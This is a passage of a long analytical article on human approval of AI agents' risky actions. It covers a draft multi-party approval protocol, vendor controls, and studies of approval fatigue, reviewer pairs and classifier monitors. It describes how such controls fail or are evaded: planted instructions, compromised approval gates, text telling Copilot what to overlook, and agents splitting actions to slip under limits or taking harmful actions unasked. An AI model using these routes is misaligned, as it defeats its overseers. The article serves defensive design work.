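| The agent submits Priya's and Tom's approvals with a command to delete the new environment | Action hash |
| Priya signs, and so does her manager, Lena, who has a valid key but isn't on the list | Roster and role |
| Somebody has registered Priya's key under Tom's name as well, and she signs as both | Distinct keys |
| The gate sends Priya's request at 10:01 and Tom's at 10:21 | Time window |

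A fifth attempt might succeed when it shouldn't. Suppose Maya is on the list instead of Ines, and she and Priya approve a request from Maya's agent. Schrock uses "initiator" for whatever proposes the action, which is typically the agent. The check compares the approver's identifier with the initiator's, so Maya passes because her identifier differs from her agent's. If the company wants two people besides Maya to approve, it has to leave her off the list whenever her agent makes the request. The base draft allows this because the executor must compare the approvers with a set that the company selected independently for that action.

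An approval meant for a single use can be used twice if two copies of a request arrive at almost the same moment and both are checked before the approval is marked as used. To prevent this, the executor has to check and mark the approval in one indivisible step. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Intent to Execution Grant*, tested this in a small reference program for financial transfers. In each of 100 trials, they made 32 simultaneous attempts to use one grant, and exactly one succeeded. The program kept its records in a single store, but Schrock warns that two executors with separate stores could each accept the same approval once.

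### A flaw in the ordering, and the draft's status

Some companies want approvals in a fixed order. For example, a security reviewer might have to decide before a manager so that the manager's opinion doesn't influence the review. Earlier revisions of EP-QUORUM included a hash of the reviewer's request in the manager's request and claimed that this proved the order.

The original chain didn't prove the order of approvals, because the gate could prepare both requests before anyone signed. The manager could sign before the reviewer, and the record would still show the reviewer first. The September 2026 revision fixes this by having the manager sign a hash of the reviewer's completed approval, including the signature, so the manager can't sign until the reviewer has. Schrock tells executors to reject the old kind of chain wherever a policy requires proof of order. The new chain still doesn't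 prove what time anyone signed, or that the manager read the reviewer's decision. Maya's policy accepts approvals in any order, so the flaw wouldn't have affected it.

EP-QUORUM is one company's individual draft. The IETF has not endorsed it, and it expires in March 2027 unless renewed. Programs in three languages produce the same results on its published test cases, but the same team maintains all three. Schrock does not claim to have formally proved the repaired ordering, and an earlier mathematical model covered only a quorum of two out of two approvers. A company could sensibly use the list of checks to examine its own approval system without adopting the protocol.

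### What products let people approve

Several companies already sell simpler controls or publish guidance on building them.

| | Actions covered | Who may approve | Can the requester approve? | Can an agent approve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripe | Payments, refunds, bank details, new administrators | Chosen staff, or everyone in a role | No, but a lone administrator can approve an agent's request | Review takes place in a dashboard or phone app for staff |
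| Snowflake | Security settings, administrator roles, encryption keys | Named users | Yes, by default, if on the list | Not through a service account |
| AWS guidance | The customer decides by risk | The customer decides | Yes, in one of the patterns | The guidance calls for human reviewers |
| GitHub | Code changes, by file and branch | Chosen teams | Not for a change they asked Copilot to make | Copilot can, if an administrator allows it |

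*Set up two-party approvals*, documentation from the payment company Stripe, is the most specific about agents. Customers can mark an API key as belonging to an agent, and default rules then require approval before the agent can use it to create refunds, payouts, outbound payments or transfers, to cancel subscriptions, or to convert currency. Customers can change or delete these rules. Once one reviewer approves, Stripe completes the action automatically.

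Stripe also lets an account with a single user set up "two-party" approval for agents' requests, because it counts the agent's key as a separate actor from the administrator. This is a useful check on the agent, but only one person takes part, so it offers no protection if the administrator is mistaken or somebody has stolen their login.

*Multi-party Approval*, from the data-hosting company Snowflake, describes a rule that by default requires two approvals, one of which may come from the requester. Customers can lower the number to one, though Snowflake recommends at least two for every rule. If a customer requires only one approval and still lets requesters approve their own requests, a requester on the approver list could apparently approve an action alone. A single rejection ends a request, so a requester can't override it by getting approval from someone else.

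Snowflake requires multi-party approval to change how long customers can recover old data, but not to delete a database. It therefore protects the ability to undo a deletion more than it prevents one. Snowflake also requires multi-party approval to reset an approver's password, change an approver's email address or change the approval rules. This partly addresses the problem of a manager who can reset both approvers' passwords.

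The bar on service accounts doesn't help if an agent works under a person's login. An agent that controls a reviewer's browser might also be able to operate Stripe's dashboard. EP-QUORUM's fingerprint or PIN check is a better defence, provided the agent can't use the approver's device.

On GitHub, administrators can require a set number of approvals from particular teams for particular files, according to GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026). They can also let Copilot's reviews count as approvals. When Copilot reviews a change, it reads its instructions from the branch that contains the change. GitHub says this lets developers test new instructions, but an author, or the author's agent, could also add text that tells Copilot what to overlook. A company that lets Copilot approve changes should at least exclude Copilot's instruction files from the paths Copilot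 may approve.

These products keep records of approvals, but outsiders usually cannot verify them. Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, examined the programming interfaces of ten systems for running agents and found none that produces an approval record a third party can verify.

### Choosing who has to approve

A company that asks people to approve every action will get careless approvals, so it has to decide which actions need approval. The UT Austin slides and two pages of AWS guidance use much the same criteria, namely how easily the company can undo the action and whom it affects. The table adapts their categories.

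| Who feels the effect | Easy to undo | Hard or impossible to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Only the requester | No approval: edit a working copy of the billing code | The requester: delete their only copy of some notes |
| Colleagues | No approval, but notify them: restart a shared test server | One other person: delete shared test data |
| Customers or outsiders | One other person: release a version that the company can withdraw | Two people: delete production |

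The requester's approval guards against an agent that has misunderstood them. It would have saved William Baude's lecture notes, because he knew which files he wanted to keep. Another person's approval also guards against a mistaken requester or a stolen login.

Under the old two-person rule, the person who asked for an action was usually one of the two, and had already thought about it. When an agent makes the request, perhaps because of a planted instruction, possibly nobody has thought about it, so the company needs two explicit approvals to get two people's judgement. Maya can give one of them if she approves the exact deletion, which is a reasonable argument for Snowflake's default. If the company is worried about Maya's motives or the security of her login, both approvers should be other people.

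AWS gives conflicting advice on low-risk changes. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends one reviewer even for low-risk writes. *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* lets low-risk, reversible actions run without review and medium-risk ones run with a notice to the operator. The second approach seems better for a coding agent, which may save files hundreds of times a day.

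The company may be unable to undo an agent's action once another organisation has acted on it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points out that after an agent agrees a deal, the other organisation may ship goods or commit its own subcontractors. An order that the company could initially cancel may become binding within hours. The gate should treat such an action as hard to undo unless someone will review it before the other organisation acts.

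Making an action reversible may be easier than finding another approver. For example, Railway's 48-hour undo period moves the deletion of a storage volume towards the left of the table, as long as somebody would notice the deletion in time and the agent can't end the period early.

The agent shouldn't decide which category its own action belongs to. AWS recommends fixed rules for this, because a planted instruction could cause a language model to classify a dangerous action as routine. A model may suggest a category, but the rules determine the final one. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) adds that if the categories are too coarse, the gate blocks safe actions, and if they are too fine, the company struggles to maintain them.

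For routine work, a reviewer can approve a type of action once, such as restarting one named test server, rather than approving each request. AWS advises limiting this standing approval to a particular command, set of parameters or resource. It also advises excluding high-risk actions or requiring reviewers to renew their approval regularly. If nobody responds to a request, the system should ask another reviewer and, if that fails, usually block the action.

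### Small actions that add up

An agent can avoid a limit on large actions by taking many small ones, even unintentionally. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) gives the example of a company that allows purchases of up to $100 each and $250 a day. If an agent makes three $90 purchases in one day, each is within the per-purchase limit, but the $270 total exceeds the daily limit. Likewise, Maya's agent could delete production one server at a time if the gate checked only for the command that deletes a whole environment.

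Many gates can't detect this because their rules read only the current request. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that a rule about the amount of one transfer has no access to earlier transfers or to a budget that agents share. The remedy is a running total. If s is what the agents have already spent or reserved, a is the new amount and B is the budget, the gate allows the action without further approval only if

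s + a ≤ B

The first two purchases bring s to $180. The third would make it $270, so the gate stops it or refers it to a person for approval. Stripe offers a partial version of this check, a condition that requires approval when the number of requests in a given period passes a threshold. This would catch a burst of small refunds but not a slow series of them.

A running total also fails if the gate checks it too early. Suppose the gate approves a $240 basket and the agent then adds another item before paying. *Compositional Policy Violations* treats this as a separate fault, because the total was correct when the gate checked it. The gate can fix this by checking the total again at payment.

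A limit on losses has to cover all of a company's agents together. *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) proposes a single shared account for irreversible actions, which counts the loss that would remain from each one after any recovery. In its main example, checks on individual actions let the agents exceed the company's limit 2.4 times over, while the shared account keeps them within it. Adding up separate risks may still understate the danger, because one false price alert could lead many agents to make the same bad purchase at once.

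Some combinations of actions cannot be checked by adding up amounts. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes a gate that records which files an agent derived from which others. If the agent copies rows from confidential invoices into a spreadsheet and then asks to send it to a supplier, an approver who sees only the file's name and the recipient has no reason to object. The gate should also show where the contents came from.

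Approvers could instead agree to a whole series of actions at the start. Zhou and Zhang suggest grouping related operations into one clearly limited request, so that a person decides once instead of twenty times. *Bounded Capability Receipts and Durable Spend Control for Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026), another draft from EMILIA Protocol, covers several actions with one approval and a shared budget. The budget has to be enforced across retries and across copies of the agent, which a signed token can't do alone. The gate also has to distinguish an action that never started from one whose result is unknown, since retrying the second could pay a supplier twice.

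### Conditions that change after approval

An approval can become stale even if the approved action stays the same, because the facts that justified it can change. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI insurance agent that may approve claims below $5,000 without a senior reviewer. The agent approves a $4,800 claim, but before the payment goes out, a new estimate puts the loss at $7,200. The approval is now stale because the estimated loss is above the agent's limit.

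The system records every fact, rule and authority that an approval depended on. If any of them changes, the system holds the action and decides again. Unrelated changes have no effect. Changing the estimate back to $4,800 doesn't restore the old approval, because the file has changed in the meantime and someone may need to know why.

In a scripted test of 42 cases, 15 approvals became invalid after people had given them. The system stopped 14 of the actions and reversed the effect of the other. The comparison system was designed never to recheck approvals, so it could not catch any of these cases. The test shows that the design works as specified on these cases, but not that it works better than an ordinary check at the moment of payment, which would also have detected the $7,200 amount.

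A harder problem is to avoid stopping actions for changes that don't matter. Suppose Priya and Tom approve the deletion because no customers still use the old environment and a recent backup exists. If someone then edits the environment's description, the deletion is still safe. If the backup fails, it isn't. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, compared three ways to tell such changes apart, using 16 infrastructure operations on a real database:

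| What the system checks before acting | Harmless changes that blocked the action |
|---|---|
| Whether anything at all has changed | 100% |
| Whether the item's version number has changed | 80% |
| Whether the stated safety conditions still hold | 0% |

All three stopped every unsafe action that the stated conditions covered. The third is clearly the best if the conditions are complete, but it can miss hazards that aren't listed. Zheng and colleagues tried five such hazards, and it missed all of them. If another team had moved its own database into Maya's old environment after the approval, and the conditions mentioned only customers and backups, the executor would delete that database too. For an action this serious, the company could reasonably check both the conditions and the version number, and accept some needless delays.

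The executor must also store the version number itself rather than rely on the model to supply it. When Zheng and colleagues used the number that the model supplied with its proposal, 4.9% of the decisions led to unsafe changes. In 43.7% of its proposals, one small model, Phi-4-mini, gave a different number from the one it had seen, and sometimes the wrong number happened to match the new version. Other models copied the number much more reliably, but the system doesn't need to depend on their accuracy.

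GitHub cancels Copilot's approval when someone adds new code, and says it treats human approvals the same way. This is a version check, so even a spelling correction can require a new review. Snowflake gives the requester three days after approval to run the exact statement again, and Stripe keeps a request open for up to 14 days. Both tie the approval to a particular action, but neither company's documentation describes rechecking the facts that persuaded the approver. A customer who relies on such facts should set a shorter period where possible, or check them separately before the action runs.

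### What valid signatures leave unproved

EP-QUORUM can establish that two registered keys signed the same action under the same policy, but Schrock openly acknowledges that this leaves a lot out.

A signature doesn't show what was on the approver's screen, which Schrock calls the gravest risk in the protocol. Priya may sign H believing it stands for the old environment when it stands for the new one. The draft therefore requires her signing program to build its display from the exact action behind H, never from a separate description. For the most serious actions, it also requires a second display from an independent source. An optional record can prove which text the program claims to have shown, but a compromised phone could still display something else.

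The agent can attach a reason of up to 280 characters, and a compromised gate could also show different reasons to different approvers, telling Priya that the environment is empty and Tom that Maya's director has already agreed. Both signatures would be valid. The draft requires every approver to receive the same reason, marked as the agent's unverified claim, but older verification programs don't check this.

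Signatures also do not prove that the approvers are honest. Priya and Tom could agree to delete production out of spite. A threat could force one of them to sign, or one person could control two registered identities. Whether someone can control two identities depends on whoever manages the register of keys. The draft gives this job to the customer because a supplier that controlled the register could enter its own key under Tom's name. The receipt can only deter collusion, by naming everyone who signed.

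Finally, Priya may be able to understand the screen but not read it. Schrock recommends recording when each approver first opened a request and when they signed. An approval two seconds after opening suggests that she didn't review the request carefully, but a gap of two minutes doesn't show that she did, because she may have been doing something else. Companies can learn more by running drills, with the approvers' consent, in which the display doesn't match the action, and counting how many people notice.

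## Experiments on human approvers, alone and in pairs

Researchers can test whether approvers read their screens by planting a request that approvers should refuse and counting how many approve it. Anthropic published the largest such experiment on AI agents in August 2026. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about how they handled permission prompts. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. No dangerous command ran, whatever the tester chose.

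The testers refused the command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions (13.6%). The classifier that replaces most permission prompts in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%).

With this many testers, chance could shift the human figure by only about two percentage points either way. It is much less certain that the figure applies to real approvers. The testers had no project to protect, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment was worth protecting. A developer whose own database is at risk might check more carefully. But the planted commands were clearly dangerous, unlike many real ones. The PocketOS agent's deletion was harmful because of the storage volume it named, a detail that a tired developer could easily have missed.

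Anthropic also had an interest in the result. It published the experiment to explain why it was making auto mode the default, and it reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. The company doesn't say who chose the dangerous commands, and a set that resembled the classifier's rules would have favoured the classifier. It also doesn't say how many safe commands each side refused in this experiment, and a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%. An earlier Anthropic test partly eases that concern, because the classifier blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions.

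Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker, because users chose their own mode and those who approve by hand may do different work. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Even if real developers caught clearly dangerous commands twice as often as Anthropic's testers did, they would still miss nearly three quarters of them.

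### Approval fatigue

The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is usually called approval fatigue, meaning that people stop paying close attention after clicking "approve" many times. Part of the drop may instead be because the testers who got through 50 prompts were the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe and an attentive reviewer would approve them too, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Users' settings are better evidence that the prompts wear people down. About 62% of users have switched off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

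*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to run without asking. In 31, the approval prompt didn't tell the user enough to decide. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

Reviewers may also become less careful over months. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes written by AI agents. Reviewers approved 27.9% of changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments on the code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Over the same months, the approval rate for human-written changes in the same projects fell, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient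 in general.

The agents' code may have improved, in which case more approvals and fewer comments would be reasonable. Yu and colleagues argue against this explanation because approval tracked each reviewer's experience better than it tracked the date. I would not put much weight on that, since a reviewer's experience always grows with time. The study has no direct measure of code quality, so it can't separate earned trust from habit.

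Approvers may not know when their own oversight has lapsed. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a preliminary study of 12 people's everyday use of AI, found that users often did not notice their lapses in oversight. A company that asks its approvers whether they still read the requests may therefore get an honest but wrong answer.

Asking a reviewer to approve more actions can make a system less safe if the reviewer's attention is limited. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches this conclusion with a model of a reviewer who tires, and adds that a guard has to limit its requests because an attacker could otherwise flood the reviewer. Anthropic's figures suggest that if a session contains one dangerous command, and 50 prompts about harmless ones are added before it, the chance that a person stops the dangerous one might fall from 17% to 5%.

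### Rules written in advance

Users could avoid many prompts by deciding in advance what an agent may do. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this approach with 113 people who didn't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's goals, and seven went beyond them, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

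Participants used one of three designs. Some reviewed every action and approved or refused it. Others saw only the actions that a model had referred to them, which included all seven that went beyond the goals. The rest wrote four rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

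| | Approve every action | Model refers some actions | Rules written in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when the system asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The rules blocked less overreach mainly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, which left those decisions for them to make during the day. They did this even for private information, where "never" would have blocked two unwanted actions without hindering the task. They couldn't have known that when they wrote the rule, so keeping the choice open was reasonable.

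When asked to approve an action, these participants said yes far more often than the others did. They approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that ran, and "allow" rules let through the other 15. If they had approved at the same rate as people who saw every action, about 61% of overreaching actions would have been blocked, slightly more than without rules.

Some of the difference in approval rates arises because the strictest participants had chosen "never" and so didn't see those prompts. But that can't explain the lower overall blocking rate, which includes actions stopped by "never" rules. People who had written rules may have felt that the screening had already happened, but Yan's data can't show whether they did, and participants in all three groups felt highly in control.

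Yan added participants to the rules group after the random assignment had ended. Among the 94 people from the original sample, the gap between rules and approving every action was larger, at 25 percentage points. The gap between rules and the model's referrals is less certain, because it wasn't reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

Not every approval here was a mistake, because a person who approves an action has authorised it by the time it runs. Most participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, and many travellers would welcome that call. Other approvals look less considered. Before the task, participants in the rules group named things the assistant should never do. In 56 cases they then received a prompt about one of those things, and they approved it in 24 of them.

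Yan's test also shows that frequent prompts aren't always worse. People who saw all 18 actions blocked the most overreach, probably because 18 prompts in a few minutes are too few to tire anyone, though coding agents can produce hundreds.

Yan proposes that software detect repeated approvals, such as those for messages to the same recipient, and suggest a narrow "allow" rule. This would turn some "ask" rules into real decisions. But Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than trust, so the suggested rule might make a bad habit permanent.

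### Fewer and fuller requests

People seem to examine plans more closely than single commands. Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. The two rates aren't quite comparable, because a user may reject a plan over a detail that has nothing to do with safety. Even so, the 39% rate shows that many users read the plans.

*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied four ways of supervising agents that operate a browser, with 48 participants on live websites. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the strategies built around a plan, but those strategies didn't help people nearly as much with stopping a problematic action once it was visible. Interviews and comments suggested that people stepped in when they could recognise that a moment needed their judgement, and that having more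 controls was not enough alone. A plan is therefore a good place to prevent problematic actions, but a company still needs a separate approval request for any dangerous step.

Supervision can help when people recognise the problem. In 14 of the 16 tasks in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants were less likely to fall for manipulative web designs when they supervised an agent. But they had to divide their attention between the agent's written plan and its on-screen actions, which may make people miss other problems.

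The information in the request also matters. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* proposes showing approvers where a file's contents came from, and tests the idea on 80 volunteers. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's instructions.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
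| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The details, the user's instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Arranging it better may have helped too, but with 20 people in each group, the last drop could be due to chance. When a violation depended on a chain of earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 such requests with either arrangement.

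These volunteers refused 45% of unsafe requests even with a short description, more than three times the rate in Anthropic's experiment. They were there to judge requests, half of which were unsafe. An approver at work is usually trying to finish something else and may see one unsafe request in a thousand, so the percentages would probably be worse in practice.

More detailed requests take longer to review, so there must be fewer of them. At 33 seconds each, 50 requests would take a developer nearly half an hour. Reviewing related changes together is one way to reduce the number. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes agents that finish a unit of work and then show all the changes at once. This suits edits to a working copy of the billing code, but not deleting the production servers, because they would be gone before Maya reviewed the batch.

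A clearer display can also mislead. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* cites *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), in which an interface helped people find agents' errors faster but also gave them false confidence. Approvers should therefore be able to open the evidence behind any summary.

### What a second reviewer could add

Suppose two people each have a probability p of catching a dangerous request, and a refusal by either one blocks it. If their mistakes are independent, the probability that the request is blocked is

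1 − (1 − p)²

If each reviewer catches 13.6% of dangerous commands, as in Anthropic's experiment, two reviewers judging independently would together catch about 25% and approve the rest. After 50 prompts, when each catches about 5%, two would catch less than 10%.

Real reviewers tend to miss the same things, because some dangerous commands look more innocent than others. If ρ is the correlation between their catches, the probability becomes

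1 − (1 − p)² − ρp(1 − p)

| Who reviews the command | Dangerous commands blocked |
|---|---|
| One person | 13.6% |
| Two people with independent mistakes | 25.3% |
| Two people whose catches have a correlation of 0.5 | 19.4% |
| Two people who make exactly the same mistakes | 13.6% |
| Three independent people, where any two approvals are enough | 5.0% |

Surprisingly, the rule in the last row, which requires approval from two of three people, is worse than a single reviewer at catching mistakes, because two people can approve a request that one careful person refuses. It does protect better against one stolen login. Snowflake avoids the problem by ending a request after a single rejection, and other companies should do the same for dangerous actions.

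Improving the approval request can prevent more unsafe approvals than adding a second approver. In the experiment with 80 volunteers, people who saw only the short description approved 55% of unsafe requests, so two such people deciding independently would both approve about 30% (0.55²). One person who saw the best version approved 24%. Each arrangement takes about 33 seconds of people's time in total and lets through roughly 85% of legitimate requests.

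Using both is stronger still. Two independent people with the best version would approve only about 6% of unsafe requests, but they would also block about a quarter of legitimate ones. That may be acceptable for deleting production, but it would be intolerable for routine edits.

### Pairs who monitor a machine

These calculations assume that people work just as hard when someone else is also checking. Researchers don't appear to have tested this with two people approving an AI agent's actions. In the closest experiments, pairs of people monitored other automated systems.

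*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) describes two experiments in which people cross-checked an automated process, alone or with a partner, while doing other tasks. People who expected the researchers to judge only the pair's joint result made fewer checks, and each found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. The partners' combined results were no better than one person's.

Psychologists call this social loafing, which means putting less effort into a shared task than into one's own. It largely disappeared when participants expected feedback on their individual performance, and pairs then found more failures than individuals did. *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* describes a related experiment. People who knew a crewmate was also monitoring the system again checked it less and were more likely to miss unexpected failures.

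If approvers of agent actions loafed to the same degree, each would catch about 10% instead of 13.6%, and two working independently would together catch about 19%. The comparison is imperfect because an approver answers a specific question and signs the answer, whereas these participants had to decide for themselves when to check. A signature makes each person's part easier to identify, which should reduce loafing, but only if someone later looks at who approved what.

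A second person's effort can also depend on whether they know the first person's answer. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, had people search images for rare targets, as radiologists do with mammograms. Second inspectors showed no sign of loafing when they couldn't see the first inspector's marks, but when they could, they spent significantly less time searching. Pairs still found more targets than individuals in both versions.

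Cymek also describes an earlier study of document checking with a similar result. Second reviewers spent less time and missed more errors when a highly reliable colleague had already checked the text, but not when the colleague was unreliable. An approver who sees that a respected senior engineer has already approved is in much the same position.

A company can let Priya and Tom decide at the same time without seeing each other's answers. Keeping their decisions independent is harder when the company wants approvals in a fixed order. The repaired version of EP-QUORUM proves that the manager signed after the reviewer, but a manager who knows the order also knows that the reviewer approved. For most dangerous actions, independence probably matters more than proof of order.

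### Double-checking in medicine

Hospitals have far more experience with requiring two signatures, and many require two nurses to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the dose from the prescription without hearing the first nurse's answer. In a primed check, the first nurse shares the answer and the second confirms it.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies of why nurses follow or skip double-checking rules. In observational studies they cite, nurses did between roughly half and nearly all of the checks hospitals required. They add that nurses often don't make the second check independently. Good evidence that double-checking reduces medication errors is scarce. An earlier review they cite found three good-quality studies, only one of which linked double-checking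 to fewer errors.

Nurses skipped checks because of interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medicine rooms or the lack of a second nurse. Some thought the check unnecessary. In *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study of children's wards, a nurse explained that the dose "was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". Staff had adopted primed checks, which the researchers call "performative at best", to get the two signatures the wards required.

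A second check can also fail when both people discuss the mistaken step. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* reports 29 errors that a double-check could still have stopped, all of which reached the simulated patient. In 14 of them, the nurses had discussed the incorrect step without recognising it as wrong.

The signature rules carry over well to agents, because a company can just as easily record two approvals without getting two judgements. The error rates do not carry over well, because nurses in an emergency work under extreme time pressure and usually have a prescription to compare with the dose. An approver may have only the agent's request.

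An independent check of an agent's action would therefore need a separate source of information. Before Tom sees the request to delete the old environment, the system could ask him to check the hosting provider's dashboard and name the environment customers are using. If his answer matches the agent's target, the deletion stops. Asking him to type the target's name from the request would be a primed check, since he could copy it without knowing what it meant.

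### Pairs with something to gain

A second approver is also supposed to make dishonesty harder. Schikora's *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (2011) tested this with 192 people in a bribery game. A participant playing a firm could send money to one playing an official, who could keep it and return a favour that cost the public more than the two players gained. Each group played ten rounds.

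In some groups, two officials decided together, and a corrupt deal required both to agree. They first chose separately. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choices and chose again. If they still disagreed, they had one minute to exchange messages, after which any remaining disagreement defaulted to the honest choice. Corrupt deals still succeeded in 42% to 47% of rounds with two officials, compared with 25% with one.

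The increase came from what happened after they disagreed. When one official initially wanted to return the favour and the other didn't, the pair ended up doing it in 73% of cases if each received the full bribe, and in 53% if they split it. In their messages, officials mostly argued about how to earn more over the coming rounds and seldom mentioned the harm to others. Had the first choices been final, corrupt deals would have succeeded in only about 24% and 22% of rounds, close to the figure for one official. (Players who knew this rule might have chosen differently, of course.)

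Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), in *Do two bribe less than one?*, had two people decide whether to offer a bribe. Adding the second person made no difference in a single round but reduced bribes when the game was repeated. A second person's effect on honesty thus seems to depend on their role and what they stand to gain.

We can't learn much about inattentive approvers from either game, because the players knew exactly what they were choosing. The games are more relevant if Priya and Tom would both benefit from a risky release, such as when they share a deadline. Letting them discuss a refusal until one gives in could then remove the protection the second person was meant to provide. The system could instead end the request when either refuses, and require a changed request or a new approver before trying again. Discussion can also correct a misunderstanding, so it makes sense to allow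 it as long as the original refusal stays on the record.

### A second kind of check

Two people looking at the same prompt share many weaknesses, which is a reason to add a different kind of check. In Anthropic's experiment, testers working alone blocked 143 of 1,053 commands. The classifier blocked 800 of the commands they approved, bringing the total to 943. A second, fully independent person would have brought it to only about 267, and it would take about 15 such people to match the classifier alone.

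Adding a person to the classifier helped much less. The testers caught 6 commands the classifier had missed, which raised the total caught from 937 to 943, or from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers' mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the classifier's 116 misses. The commands the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people to spot too.

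This probably understates what a person can contribute, because the planted commands were dangerous whatever the user wanted. The classifier is weaker when the answer depends on what the user agreed to, which the user already knows. In Anthropic's earlier test on 52 real overeager actions, it missed 17%. In most of the misses the company examined, it had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. For example, it could take "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the history of a shared code branch.

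In one independent test, the classifier initially missed 12% of the attacks designed by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, and missed 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. In another, AmPermBench, which Yan cites, automated permission systems missed some attempts to gain extra access when the instructions were deliberately ambiguous. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production.

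A classifier can check routine actions so that people have time to review riskier ones. If it wrongly blocks 0.4% of routine actions, an agent that takes 500 safe actions will cause about two needless interruptions instead of hundreds of prompts. Maya then has time to review a full request before the agent releases a repair, as do Priya and Tom before it deletes an environment. Fixed rules should still send releases and deletions like these to people, even if the classifier labels them safe.

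People may relax when they know that software has already checked an action. Cymek notes that recent research suggests social loafing may also occur in teams of humans and robots. Anthropic's testers didn't know that a classifier would judge the same commands, so their test didn't measure this effect. People also often miss targets they seldom see. Airports counter this by inserting images of fake weapons into baggage scans. A company could similarly test approvers with an occasional dangerous request that its software will never run, then tell each approver privately whether they caught it.
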